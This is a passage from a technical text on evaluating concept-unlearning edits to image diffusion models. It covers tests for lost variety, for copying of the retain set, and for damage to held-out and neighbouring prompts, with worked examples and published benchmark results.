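Next-token entropy and self-BLEU measure different things. A model could put nearly all its probability on one first word and still give varied answers, or spread its probability over many first words and still give essentially the same answer each time. Self-BLEU compares complete sampled answers, which is slower but closer to what a user would notice.

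### What a fall in variety shows

If variety falls on retained prompts while the settings match and fidelity holds steady, the edit has narrowed the model's outputs. This doesn't show that the model is copying, because a model that keeps producing the same six dogs may have invented all six. A model can also copy without losing variety. The lookup table returns only copies, yet its Vendi score, recall and coverage would be about as high as those of real photographs.

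Low variety on target prompts can occur whether the concept was removed or only suppressed. If the model draws the same brown dog for every "cat" prompt, the edit may have only redirected the word. But models that never learned a concept can be repetitive too, as the ones trained without Van Gogh's pictures were. A variety score also cannot show whether the dog is copied from a photograph in the retain set, because it does not compare the two.

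## Testing whether outputs copy the retain set

The most direct way to check whether a repeated brown dog is a retain-set photograph is to search the retain set for it. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar retained pictures, called its *nearest neighbours*, and someone compares them with it. An obvious duplicate is strong evidence of copying. Most pairs look only somewhat alike, though, so the researcher also needs to know how much resemblance to expect from a model that copies nothing.

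### Nearest neighbours and their baseline

As with variety scores, researchers usually compare features rather than pixels. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, measure the distance from a picture x to a training set as

d(x) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(f(x), f(t)) over all training pictures t

where f turns a picture into a vector of features. The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

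A small distance alone is weak evidence of copying, partly because distance also reflects image quality. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues sorted horse images from BigGAN, a large GAN, by their distance to the training set, and the images looked worse as the distance grew. Among the closest fifth, however, quality did not change with distance, so differences in distance there are more likely to reflect copying.

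Another approach compares an output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for outputs that are at least 1.5 times closer to the first than to the second. A generated picture of a dog at distances of 10 and 40 would qualify, but one at distances of 10 and 11 would not, since it probably resembles a whole group of photographs. But if the retain set contains the same photograph twice, the rule misses a perfect copy of it because the two nearest neighbours are equally close.

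Held-out retained data give a better baseline, because their distances to the retain set show how alike two dog pictures normally are. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison for BigGAN and found that the generated pictures were closer to the training set than the held-out pictures were. Their held-out pictures came from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made to resemble the CIFAR-10 training data, so part of the gap may come from differences between the collections. Randomly splitting one collection into training and held-out pictures avoids this problem.

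Work on synthetic tabular data uses a simple version of the comparison. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) measures the share of generated records that are closer to the training data than to an equally large held-out set, which should be about 50% without copying. If the sets differ in size, *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) gives the expected share as the training set's fraction of the combined data. With 2,000 retained dogs and 500 held-out dogs, 80% of generated dogs should be closer to a retained one.

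The two sets must also have the same make-up. If the retained dogs were mostly terriers and the held-out dogs mostly greyhounds, a model that drew new terriers would wrongly appear to be copying. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) balanced its training and held-out sets on background variables before comparing them, and the shares for its two models were 49.8% and 50.0%.

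### The three-sample test

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) turned the comparison with held-out data into a statistical test. The test uses the training set, n held-out examples and m generated examples. It measures the distance from each held-out and generated example to its nearest training example, then counts the pairs of one generated and one held-out example in which the generated example's distance is larger. This count is the *Mann-Whitney U*.

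There are mn pairs, so U/mn estimates the chance that a random generated example is further from the training set than a random held-out example. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the chance is one half. The last step converts U into a z-score, which measures how far it is from the expected value in standard deviations:

z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A strongly negative z indicates copying, because the generated examples are systematically too close to the training set. A strongly positive z means they are too far from it, as they might be if the model was damaged more generally.

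Suppose the generated distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the held-out distances are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The generated distance is larger in none of the 25 pairs, so U = 0. By chance, U would average 12.5 with a standard deviation of √(25 × 11/12), or about 4.79, which gives z ≈ −2.6. There are 252 equally likely ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five, so the probability of getting this result by chance is 1 in 252. Five examples per group are too few for the z-score, and Meehan and colleagues ask for more than 20.

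The z-score measures the strength of the evidence, not the amount of copying. If U/mn is 0.48, z is about −0.5 with 100 examples in each group and −4.9 with 10,000. U/mn is worth reporting as well, because a very large sample can make a trivial difference look alarming.

One test over all the data can also miss copying in one region if the model draws badly in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training set into clusters of similar examples, compute z within each cluster, and average the results:

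C_T = Σ P(π) · z(π) / Σ P(π)

Here P(π) is the share of held-out examples in cluster π, and the sums cover only clusters with enough generated examples. In a VAE trained on handwritten digits, one cluster had a z of −8.54 and another had +3.30. The average can also hide such differences, since two equally weighted clusters with z scores of −6 and +6 give a C_T of 0. The scores for each cluster are therefore worth reading, and they also show which pictures to inspect.

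To check that the test works, Meehan and colleagues built simple generators that add a little noise to randomly chosen training examples. As the noise decreased, the generators became near-perfect copiers and C_T became sharply negative, but FID did not respond. Zero was a less exact boundary between overfitting and underfitting. On handwritten digits, the generator with the best-fitting amount of noise scored as slightly overfitted, and Meehan and colleagues describe scores from about −13 to 13 as the transition. A C_T of −5 on real pictures therefore needs to be compared with another model's score before anyone calls it copying.

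### Copying in small pockets

An edited model might copy a few retained photographs very closely and draw everything else a little worse than before. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, show that the three-sample test can miss this pattern, and they propose a more local definition. It draws a ball around a training example and compares how often real data and generated outputs fall inside. Let p be the distribution of the data and q that of the generator. An output is a copy of a training example x if it lies in some ball B, centred on x, for which

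q(B) ≥ λ · p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

The number λ sets how over-represented the ball must be, and γ keeps the ball small. The *data-copy rate* is the share of outputs that copy any training example.

For example, with λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025, a ball that contains 0.01% of real dog pictures is small enough to count. If the generator puts at least 0.2% of its dogs in that ball, those dogs are copies. In a sample of 10,000 generated dogs, that would be about 20 dogs in the ball instead of the expected one.

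Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 points arranged in two crescents. Their generator sometimes produced near-copies of 20 chosen points and otherwise produced new points with too much noise. The table shows when each method found statistically significant copying. Neither method found any for a perfect generator.

| Method | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
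|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copy rate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Three-sample test, 1 cluster | no | no | no | no |
| Three-sample test, 5 or 10 clusters | no | no | no | yes |
| Three-sample test, 20 clusters | no | no | yes | yes |

The three-sample test failed even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues used its score for the worst cluster, because the noisy points in each cluster offset the copied ones.

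The method is harder to apply to pictures than to these points on a flat plane. A ball small enough to represent copying will usually contain no real example except the one at its centre, so the method has to estimate p(B) from a larger ball. It assumes that the data locally fill a space of k dimensions, in which halving the radius divides the probability by 2^k. If a ball holds 1% of the data, a ball with half its radius would hold 0.25% if k is 2, but about 0.001% if k is 10. A small error in k can therefore change which outputs count as copies.

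The method's guarantee also requires generating a number of samples that grows with the square of the training set's size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that generating them takes negligible compute, which is less reasonable for a slow diffusion model. For now, the definition is more useful as a reason to look for small clusters of outputs around individual retained pictures than as a test to run in full.

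### Closeness without copying

Mode collapse can make a model appear to copy its training data. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) computed C_T for generators trained on CIFAR-10, then recomputed it with test images in place of the training set. The scores hardly changed, even though the generators could not have copied images they had never seen. The paper suggests that C_T mainly responds to reduced variety in the generated images.

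If a model draws only typical dogs, facing forwards on grass, its pictures will have close matches in any large collection of dogs. Held-out photographs include rare breeds and odd angles, which have more distant neighbours. The generated distances are then smaller on average even if every dog is new. This could also explain Meehan and colleagues' results for BigGAN, because the settings where C_T was well below zero, which were most of those tested, also restricted the variety of the pictures.

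Comparing outputs with held-out pictures is a useful control, because copying should make outputs close to the training set but not to pictures the model never saw. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* also tried reversing the measurement, by finding the generated picture nearest to each training picture and each held-out picture. Mode collapse affects both groups in much the same way, while copying brings generated pictures closer only to the training group.

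The reversed test was insensitive to mode collapse, but its scores did not track the number of memorised pictures well. The paper recommends searching for copies directly, using a pixel distance calibrated for each picture, although this takes a lot of work and needs tuning. A search of 100,000 pictures from each of 41 generators found exact copies of CIFAR-10 images, but no conclusive copies from three larger collections. The statistical test is therefore more useful for deciding where to search than whether a model copies.

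### Applying the test to an edited model

No published study appears to run the three-sample test on an edited generator with the retain set as its reference. The version below is a proposal, and how well it works is unknown. It replaces the training set in Meehan and colleagues' test with the retain set and uses held-out retained data as the baseline.

Consider again the invented generator that must forget cats, whose retain set has 2,000 dogs. Before the edit, the developer randomly sets aside 2,200 other dogs from the same source. Of these, 200 are the baseline and 2,000 form a second reference set, which the edit never uses. The two reference sets must be the same size because a larger one offers more chances of a close match. After the edit, the developer generates 200 dogs with the original model and 200 with the edited one, using the same settings, and computes z against each reference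 set. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Model | z, retain set | z, second reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Edited, copies retained dogs | −11.2 | −0.7 |
| Edited, draws only typical dogs | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Edited, generally damaged | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Only the copying model's outputs are much closer to the retain set than to the second set. Without the last column, the model that draws typical dogs would also appear to copy the retain set.

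The original model needs the same test because it may already have memorised some of the retained photographs. If its z against the retain set is also −11.2, the edit probably didn't cause the copying. This comparison matters most when the original model trained on the retain set but not on the held-out data. If it trained on both, that training favours neither set, so a shift towards the retain set after the edit is stronger evidence that the edit caused the copying.

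Some edits use retained pictures that the original model generated, such as the 800 pictures of clothed people in SalUn's nudity edit. The developer can then produce as many held-out pictures as needed by running the same prompt with new seeds. The original model's outputs come from the same distribution as the held-out pictures, so its z should be close to zero. If it isn't, the set-up probably has a mistake.

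Target and retained prompts need separate tests. Suppose a model's 20 pictures for "cat" are all copies of dog pictures in the retain set, and its 180 pictures for "dog" are new. Testing all 200 together against 200 held-out dog pictures would give a U/mn of about 0.45 and a z of about −1.7, which is weak evidence of copying. Testing the 20 "cat" pictures alone would give a z of about −7.4. The baseline for "cat" should show whatever the model now produces for that prompt, in this case dogs. If the model produces noise instead, photographs are not a sensible baseline, but noise is unlikely to be a copy of anything.

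When "cat" always returns the same dog, the z-score exaggerates the evidence because the repeated outputs amount to a single observation. Suppose that dog is closer to the retain set than 95% of held-out dogs are. Two hundred repetitions of it would give a z of about −16, although one new dog in twenty would be that close by chance. The developer should group near-identical outputs, keep one from each group, and compare these with their nearest retained neighbours by eye.

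If the edit deliberately redirects target prompts to neighbouring concepts in the retain set, some similarity to the retain set is intended. It would still be a problem if a prompt naming one person produced the face of a different, retained person.

### What data unlearning measures instead

Evaluations of data unlearning, the removal of particular training examples, check for memorised copies of the pictures that the edit was supposed to remove. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, removed six celebrity photographs, one at a time, from a generator trained on 30,000 faces. They had the model reconstruct each photograph from a noisy version and scored its similarity to the original with SSCD, as Shi and colleagues later did.

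| Model | FID | SSCD with the removed face |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned on retained faces only | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| SISS, Alberti and colleagues' method | 25.1 | 0.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 334.3 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning on the other faces improved FID by a third but did nothing to remove the target. The improvement could come from better faces or from faces closer to the retained photographs, and neither score distinguishes the two. Large-scale copying seems unlikely after only 60 steps on nearly 30,000 faces.

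The model could more easily copy the retain set in their Stable Diffusion experiment. They edited the model to stop it from reproducing a known training image for each of 45 prompts. They drew the forget and retain sets from 128 generated pictures per prompt, as Shi and colleagues later did. An edit succeeded if none of 16 new pictures copied the training image and image quality stayed above a threshold throughout.

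SISS succeeded on almost 90% of the prompts. But, as with Shi and colleagues' checks, a model that returned the same attractive retained picture 16 times would also have succeeded, because the test did not compare outputs with the retain set. Sixteen images is also a small sample, since a model that still reproduced the training image 17% of the time would pass about one time in twenty.

Poor image quality can also produce a low similarity score. Park and Park (2025) point out in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* that a blurry reconstruction gets a very low SSCD. Their normalised version changes the original photograph by a fixed amount in the direction of the reconstruction, then measures SSCD on the result, so that the score depends on the direction of the change and not its size.

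The adjustment can reverse a ranking. EraseDiff, which had badly damaged the face generator, scored 0.13 on ordinary SSCD and SISS scored 0.34, so EraseDiff seemed to forget more. On the normalised score, where lower is also better, EraseDiff had 0.55 and SISS 0.43. (Park and Park list the original model's SSCD as 1.257. That is the value Alberti and colleagues report for a different measure, and their SSCD for it is 0.87.)

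Park and Park also ran membership tests, which use a model's errors to infer whether it was trained on a particular picture. In one test, the original model's error was 13 on held-out faces. After SISS, the error on the removed faces was 1,191. A model never trained on those faces should have roughly the same error on them as on held-out ones, so the edit had made the removed faces stand out. The same kind of test could compare retained with held-out pictures before and after an edit. A wider gap in error afterward would suggest that the edit had fitted the model more closely to the retain set, although it wouldn't show that the model reproduces those pictures when prompted.

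### Sample size, duplicates and features

The number of held-out pictures limits how finely the three-sample test can divide the data. Meehan and colleagues had only 50 for each ImageNet class, so they could use only three clusters per class. Edits with small retain sets often leave more pictures to hold out. Ko and colleagues' edits used 1% of the available CIFAR-10 data, so the other 99% could have supplied the held-out baseline.

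Copying is most likely when the retain set is small. *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reduced its retain set from 100 pictures per class to as few as one, and repeated the remaining pictures to match the size of the forget set. With five pictures per class, the edit used each one 20 times. Performance fell only slightly, but a copying test would show whether the model had started to reproduce those pictures.

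A model can also begin to copy the retain set partway through an edit. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same split of training and held-out data at every checkpoint and generates 4,000 pictures for each evaluation. A developer could do the same during an edit and stop when the outputs begin to move closer to the retain set but not to the held-out data.

Duplicates can hide copying, because a photograph that appears in both the retain set and the held-out data has a held-out distance of zero, which makes real copies look normal by comparison. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, so developers should group them before splitting the data and keep each group within one split. Photographs of the same dog taken on the same afternoon also belong in one group. Developers should separately check for duplicates within the retain set, because diffusion models are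 especially prone to memorising repeated images.

Once a search has found copies, it helps to count how many different retained pictures they reproduce. If a model draws evenly from N stored pictures, m outputs should include about N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^m) different ones. For 1,000 outputs and 2,000 retained pictures of dogs, that is about 787. *Spatial Functa* (2023) made this comparison for a model that had memorised CIFAR-10 images. With even draws, 5,000 outputs per class should have matched about 3,161 of the 5,000 training pictures in that class. They matched fewer, so the model reproduced some pictures much more often than others. The same count for an edited model would show whether it copies from across the retain set or mostly repeats a few photographs.

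What counts as a copy depends on the features used to compare images. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method compared pixels, it would miss a generator that passes training pictures through a colour filter. Features trained to recognise objects might match the filtered picture to the original, but they might also be so similar for two different brown terriers that one is mistaken for a copy of the other. Running the test with pixels, general image features and a copy detector such as SSCD makes the result less likely to depend on a weakness in any one of them.

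No overall distance is good at finding partial copies. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes a tabular data generator that leaked rare values identifying individual people, but the generated records were far from the originals because the other columns differed. An image generator could likewise put a distinctive collar from one retained photograph on an otherwise new dog. Comparing small patches might detect the collar, but it would also produce many more chance matches, so the held-out baseline would need the same patch-by-patch comparison.

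## Testing retained prompts that the edit never saw

Tests for copying do not detect an overfitted model that can draw new dogs but cannot put one on a boat. A more direct test compares how much the edit worsened the model's outputs on the prompts it used and on similar prompts it never used.

### The generalisation gap

Take any score for which higher is better, such as the CLIP score or retained accuracy. The *loss* on a set of prompts is the original model's score minus the edited model's score. The *generalisation gap* is then

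gap = loss on held-out retained prompts − loss on retain-set prompts

Suppose the original model scores 0.35 on the retain-set prompts and 0.31 on the held-out prompts, and the edited model scores 0.34 and 0.25. The scores drop by 0.01 and 0.06, and the 0.05 gap between those drops suggests overfitting. If the edited model had scored 0.29 and 0.25, both scores would have dropped by 0.06, which would suggest general damage.

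Comparing the edited model's two scores directly would be misleading, because the held-out prompts may have been harder from the start. In the first example, those scores differ by 0.09, but the original model's scores already differed by 0.04. Reporting both losses along with the gap is useful because a gap of zero could mean either that the edit did no harm or that it harmed everything equally. A model with losses of 0.04 and 0.10 is probably both damaged and overfitted.

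The test reveals more when the held-out prompts differ more from the retain set. In the invented example of a generator that must forget cats, "dog" is a retained prompt and a dog on a boat is a held-out one. The original model drew 950 correct pictures out of 1,000 for the first and 900 out of 1,000 for the second, while one of the overfitted models drew 962 and 312. Its share of correct pictures rose by 0.012 on the retained prompt and fell by 0.588 on the held-out one, so the gap is 0.600. If the developer had held out "a photo of a dog" instead, the gap would have been close to zero, because the retain set covers ordinary dogs well. Held-out prompts should therefore include new subjects, settings and combinations, not just new wordings.

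Some subjects are also more fragile than others, which can produce a gap without any overfitting. The developer can correct for this by splitting the subjects into two random halves and running the edit twice, swapping the halves' roles for the second run. If one half always loses 0.02 more than the other, an overfitting effect of 0.05 would produce gaps of 0.07 and 0.03, which average to 0.05.

### Forty concepts used, forty held out

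Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* for TRuST, their method for editing Stable Diffusion 1.5. TRuST generates a picture of the target, computes its CLIP score, and fine-tunes only the cross-attention weights that affect that score most. It chooses these weights again after every step, whereas SalUn chooses its weights once. One version of TRuST's objective, called CIP, penalises the number of weights that strongly influence the target. The objective also includes the ordinary training error on pictures of concepts to preserve.

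Those pictures normally cover 80 everyday concepts from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. For this test, Mansi and colleagues used 40 of the concepts in the edit and held out the other 40.

| Model | CLIP score, 40 concepts used | CLIP score, 40 concepts held out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3101 | 0.3091 |
| Edited, after 50 steps | 0.3053 | 0.3068 |
| Loss | 0.0048 | 0.0023 |

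The generalisation gap is −0.0025, so the held-out concepts lost slightly less than the ones the edit used. (Mansi and colleagues also report a "gap", but theirs is the difference between the two columns within a single model.) With one split and no error estimate, a difference this small is best treated as zero. There is no sign of overfitting, and both losses are under 2% of the original score.

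TRuST also has less opportunity to overfit than many other edits. Mansi and colleagues list 100 steps for a CIP edit and 1,300 for SalUn, so their result is weak evidence about SalUn. It also comes from a model at step 50, and a gap could appear later.

The split is still more informative than TRuST's main results, in which FID rose by only 0.016. For those results, Mansi and colleagues took both the preserved pictures and the test captions from COCO's validation set. A model that had become good only at COCO-like pictures could do well on that test.

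CLIP scores also don't measure whether the pictures for a held-out concept have become less varied. A developer could check that by computing a Vendi score for each prompt and calculating the gap from those scores. If the original model averages 12 on both halves, and the edited model averages 11 on the concepts used in the edit and 6 on those held out, the losses are 1 and 6. The edit would have reduced variety much more for the held-out concepts.

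In a separate test, Mansi and colleagues edited the model to forget Van Gogh's style and gave it 300 prompts for various objects in that style. After ten steps, the style score had fallen from 0.883 to 0.183 and the object score from 0.933 to 0.817. The object score is useful because a model that ignored the whole prompt would also get a low style score. Mansi and colleagues traced the lost objects to natural subjects such as roses and trees, and suggest that the model associates these with Van Gogh because he painted them so often. If so, the edit damaged concepts close to the target, which is a different fault from overfitting to the retain set.

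### Large losses with no seen prompts for comparison

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on what edits do to new prompts. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, they tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two benchmarks of *composition*, the ability to put the right objects, colours, numbers and positions together in one picture. T2I-CompBench++ has eight categories, including colour, texture and spatial relations. GenEval tests single objects, pairs of objects, colours, positions and counting. The researchers left out benchmark prompts that mentioned nudity.

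The erasure test used 200 prompts from I2P, a set that tends to produce inappropriate pictures. The original model scored 0% on them, so any erasure came from the edit. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Erasure | Change on T2I-CompBench++ | Change on GenEval | FID (original 17.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% | 73.1 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −96.5% | 49.5 |
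| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −70.2% | 23.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −10.2% | 18.5 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | – | 18.5 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −11.1% | 18.0 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% | 18.0 |
| FMN | 32.0% | −3.5% | −5.4% | 17.7 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure usually weakens composition. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff fit that pattern, but ResAlign-u and ACE erased nearly everything and lost little or no compositional ability on average. FMN lost more than ACE while erasing much less.

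The averages also hide differences between kinds of prompt. ACE's score on T2I-CompBench++ did not change overall, but it fell by 31% on prompts about where objects are in the picture and rose by 9% on textures. Some of these percentages are misleadingly large because the original model was poor at the task. The original model's GenEval score for position was 0.033, so a rise to 0.035 appears in the results as a gain of almost 8%.

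The results for single objects and pairs are more useful, because they distinguish failing to draw an object from failing to combine two. AdvUnlearn trains a model against prompts designed to bring the target back. Its score was 0.931 for single objects, slightly above the original model's 0.925, but fell from 0.351 to 0.199 for pairs. The model could still draw the objects, but often left one out of a pair. SalUn's score for single objects fell to 0.328, so most of its failures had little to do with combining objects.

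These results don't establish overfitting, because the study has scores for new prompts but not for the prompts each edit used to preserve other abilities. If SalUn, which lost 48% on new prompts, lost only 5% on its retain-set prompts, that would suggest overfitting. A 48% loss on those prompts too would suggest general damage. Even ESD, which has no retain set to overfit, lost about a tenth of its score on both benchmarks.

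One result is weak evidence against overfitting in SalUn. Komaei Koma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the I2P prompts without nudity, for instance changing "a naked man" to "a man". These prompts should be fairly close to SalUn's retain set, if the edit used Fan and colleagues' pictures of clothed people. Yet SalUn's score for matching the rewritten prompts fell by 74%, more than its average loss on either benchmark. The comparison is rough, because the scores differ and I2P prompts can be much more elaborate than "a photo of a person wearing clothes".

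AdvUnlearn looks more like a case of overfitting. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), AdvUnlearn's default retain set consists of COCO prompts. Its FID on COCO stayed close to the original model's, while its T2I-CompBench++ score fell by more than a third. But FID hardly penalises a model for leaving an object out of a picture, so the same damage could exist on COCO prompts without affecting FID. Scoring both sets of prompts with the same composition test would show whether the damage is limited to the T2I-CompBench++ prompts.

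Komaei Koma and colleagues also examined the images and found that SalUn and Scissorhands often produced plain, repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, which they call mode collapse. EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt. They saw these patterns with several seeds but did not calculate a variety score. Ko and colleagues had already noticed that SalUn produced men in front of walls, so the repetition is probably real. It shows that the outputs became less varied, but testing whether the model learned the walls from the retain set would require comparing them with the walls in that set.

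### Choosing prompts by distance from the target

Edits usually do the most harm to concepts close to the target. When Mansi and colleagues removed dogs without the term that preserves other concepts, the model also got worse at cats, while mountains and rocks seemed unaffected. A single average over all held-out prompts can hide this, so it is better to group the prompts by how closely they relate to the target.

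Some concepts usually appear in the same pictures as the target. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, call the harmless ones CARE. Their examples are people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh, and fresh water for the tench, a fish. To compute a CARE score, they generate pictures from prompts that contain one such concept, then use CLIP to compare each picture with the concept's name and 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranks the concept's name as the best match.

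Testing retained prompts that the edit never saw can expose damage that broader scores miss. After MACE, which edits cross-attention with small trained add-ons, removed Van Gogh's style, the CARE score for stars fell from 0.89 to 0.05, even though FID on COCO improved from 14.1 to 12.6. After the nudity edits, the score for people fell from 0.97 in the original model to 0.36 with AdvUnlearn and 0.11 with another method, STEREO.

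However, CARE scores depend heavily on the network that does the matching. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar network, SigLIP, AdvUnlearn's score rose to 0.80, the highest of any model, and the original model's fell to 0.47. They describe the ranking as consistent, but it changed. The CLIP version agreed well with human judgements across three concepts and five models (correlation 0.905), so it is sensible to also have people check a sample.

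It also matters whether the edit trained the model to preserve the concept being tested. Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, builds a list of harmless co-occurring words and trains the model to preserve them. Their example list for nudity includes "person", the word they then use for the CARE score, so ReCARE's 0.94 is a score on a concept the model was trained to preserve. Testing a harmless co-occurring word that was not on the list would show whether the protection generalises.

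*Close neighbours* are concepts that resemble the target or belong to the same category. Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts, to test four kinds of neighbour. They used CLIP as a classifier to measure how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 still generated the neighbour after edits with five methods. One of these methods, Receler, adds small trained layers to cross-attention.

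| Kind of neighbour | Example: removed, tested | Original | UCE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | cat, tiger | 85.0% | 82.7% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar artists | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69.0% | 61.0% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Same category | goldfish, koi | 92.1% | 87.5% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Common pairs | sun, moon | 88.5% | 86.1% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least harm, but it also removed less. For the erased objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 42% of UCE's pictures, compared with 8% of Receler's. Recognition scores also don't capture a loss of quality. In the paper's first version, *EraseBench* (2025), eleven people compared pictures of neighbouring concepts from the original model and UCE. They preferred the original model's quality in 74% of comparisons, although UCE's recognition scores had hardly fallen for most kinds of neighbour.

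People may not guess which concepts a model treats as neighbours, so Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, automatically selected the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated most similar to each target. For Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, these included "banana", which few developers would have thought to test. The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with two after unlearning with ESD and one with Receler. With MACE, the colour was sometimes wrong. Ten pictures per word is a small sample.

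A neighbour can also be too close to the target to serve as a retained prompt. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a case where "a painting of starry night" still produced Van Gogh's style after an SPM edit to remove it. An ideal edit would change that picture, so worse retention on this prompt could mean the edit worked. Before the edit, a developer can run the target detector on the original model's pictures for each held-out prompt and drop the prompts that already produce the target.

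Prompts that name the target can still test retained abilities if the score covers only the other details. If the target is "cat", the prompt "a cat beside a red teapot" should still produce the red teapot. Moon, Lee and colleagues call this selective alignment. A language model lists the other objects in a prompt and writes a question about each, and a second model that can interpret images answers them. They used 1,000 prompts for each target but left out nudity and other unsafe content, because those concepts tend to affect the whole scene.

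The original model included only 56% of the other details, a lower share than four of the seven edits compared with it. Moon, Lee and colleagues suspect that drawing the target makes it harder to fit everything else in. An edit can therefore appear to improve the model just by leaving the target out. A fairer baseline might be the original model's score on the same prompt without the target's name, such as "a red teapot".

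*Unrelated prompts*, such as COCO captions, show whether damage has spread across the whole model, but they are a poor substitute for the other groups. When MACE removed celebrities in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, FID on COCO captions improved slightly, from 13.2 to 13.0, but the share of neighbouring words the model could draw fell from 48% to 24%.

To measure overfitting, the seen and held-out prompts need to be at similar distances from the target. The invented losses below show why.

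| Model | Neighbours, used | Neighbours, held out | Unrelated, used | Unrelated, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Damaged near the target | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Within each group, the overfitted model has a gap of 0.05 and the other model has no gap. But if a developer used only unrelated prompts in the edit and tested only neighbours, the gap for the model damaged near the target would be 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, which would wrongly suggest overfitting. If the retain set contains no neighbours, as many do not, the developer can repeat the edit with half of the neighbours added and check whether results on the other half also improve.

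### Comparing pictures from the same seed

All of these scores judge the original and edited models separately and then subtract. It is also possible to compare their pictures directly, using the same prompt and seed. *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* measures the LPIPS distance between the two pictures and averages it over retained prompts and seeds:

I = average of LPIPS(original model's picture, edited model's picture)

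A score of zero means that the edit changed nothing on those prompts.

In the paper's test on a text-to-image model with 2 billion parameters, EraseDiff and Selective Amnesia removed Van Gogh's style but also spoiled pictures in the style of Vermeer. Both methods' FID and CLIP scores stayed close to the original model's, but their same-seed distances were clearly higher than those of the paper's own methods.

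One of those methods, OVW, trains the edited model to match the original model's noise predictions on a broad set of retained prompts. It preserved Vermeer's style only when it also matched the original model on a second set of "help" prompts, chosen because they were related to the target. A broad retain set can therefore fail to protect concepts close to the target, even when the model is trained directly to keep its outputs the same.

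The original model's distance from itself is zero, so the generalisation gap is just the edited model's average distance on held-out prompts minus its average distance on retain-set prompts. If those averages are 0.35 and 0.12, the gap is 0.23. A small distance on held-out prompts also suggests that the edited model has kept its variety, which the CLIP score can't show. If each of its pictures closely matches the original model's, the set must be about as varied as before.

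Using the same seeds makes other scores more precise too. Suppose CLIP scores vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.03, and a developer generates 400 pictures with each model. With unrelated seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.0021, almost as large as the gap in Mansi and colleagues' experiment. With shared seeds, the developer can subtract picture by picture. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error falls to 0.0005. (Both figures treat the pictures as independent, which is optimistic when many of them show the same subject.)

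A large same-seed distance is harder to interpret than a small one. An edited model might replace a terrier on the left of the image with an equally good spaniel on the right, which LPIPS would count as a big change. A model retrained without the target would also differ from the original, since its random starting weights and training data would be different. If a few such retrained models are available, their distances from the original show how much change to expect.

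The gap between seen and held-out prompts is useful even without a retrained model to compare against. If the prompts are split in half at random, retraining should produce a gap near zero because it would treat both halves alike. If an edited model's pictures stay the same on the half it used but drift on the other half, the retain set is keeping the first half's pictures from changing. Measuring the gap again with human ratings or a composition test would show whether the pictures that drifted also got worse.

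## Looking for the concept without changing the weights

A model edited to remove cats can do well on every retained prompt, seen or unseen, and still be able to draw cats. One way to check is to keep its weights fixed and give it some help, such as part of a cat picture or a different sampling procedure. If cats reappear, the edit may only have suppressed them. But the result is hard to interpret when the help itself contains part of the cat.

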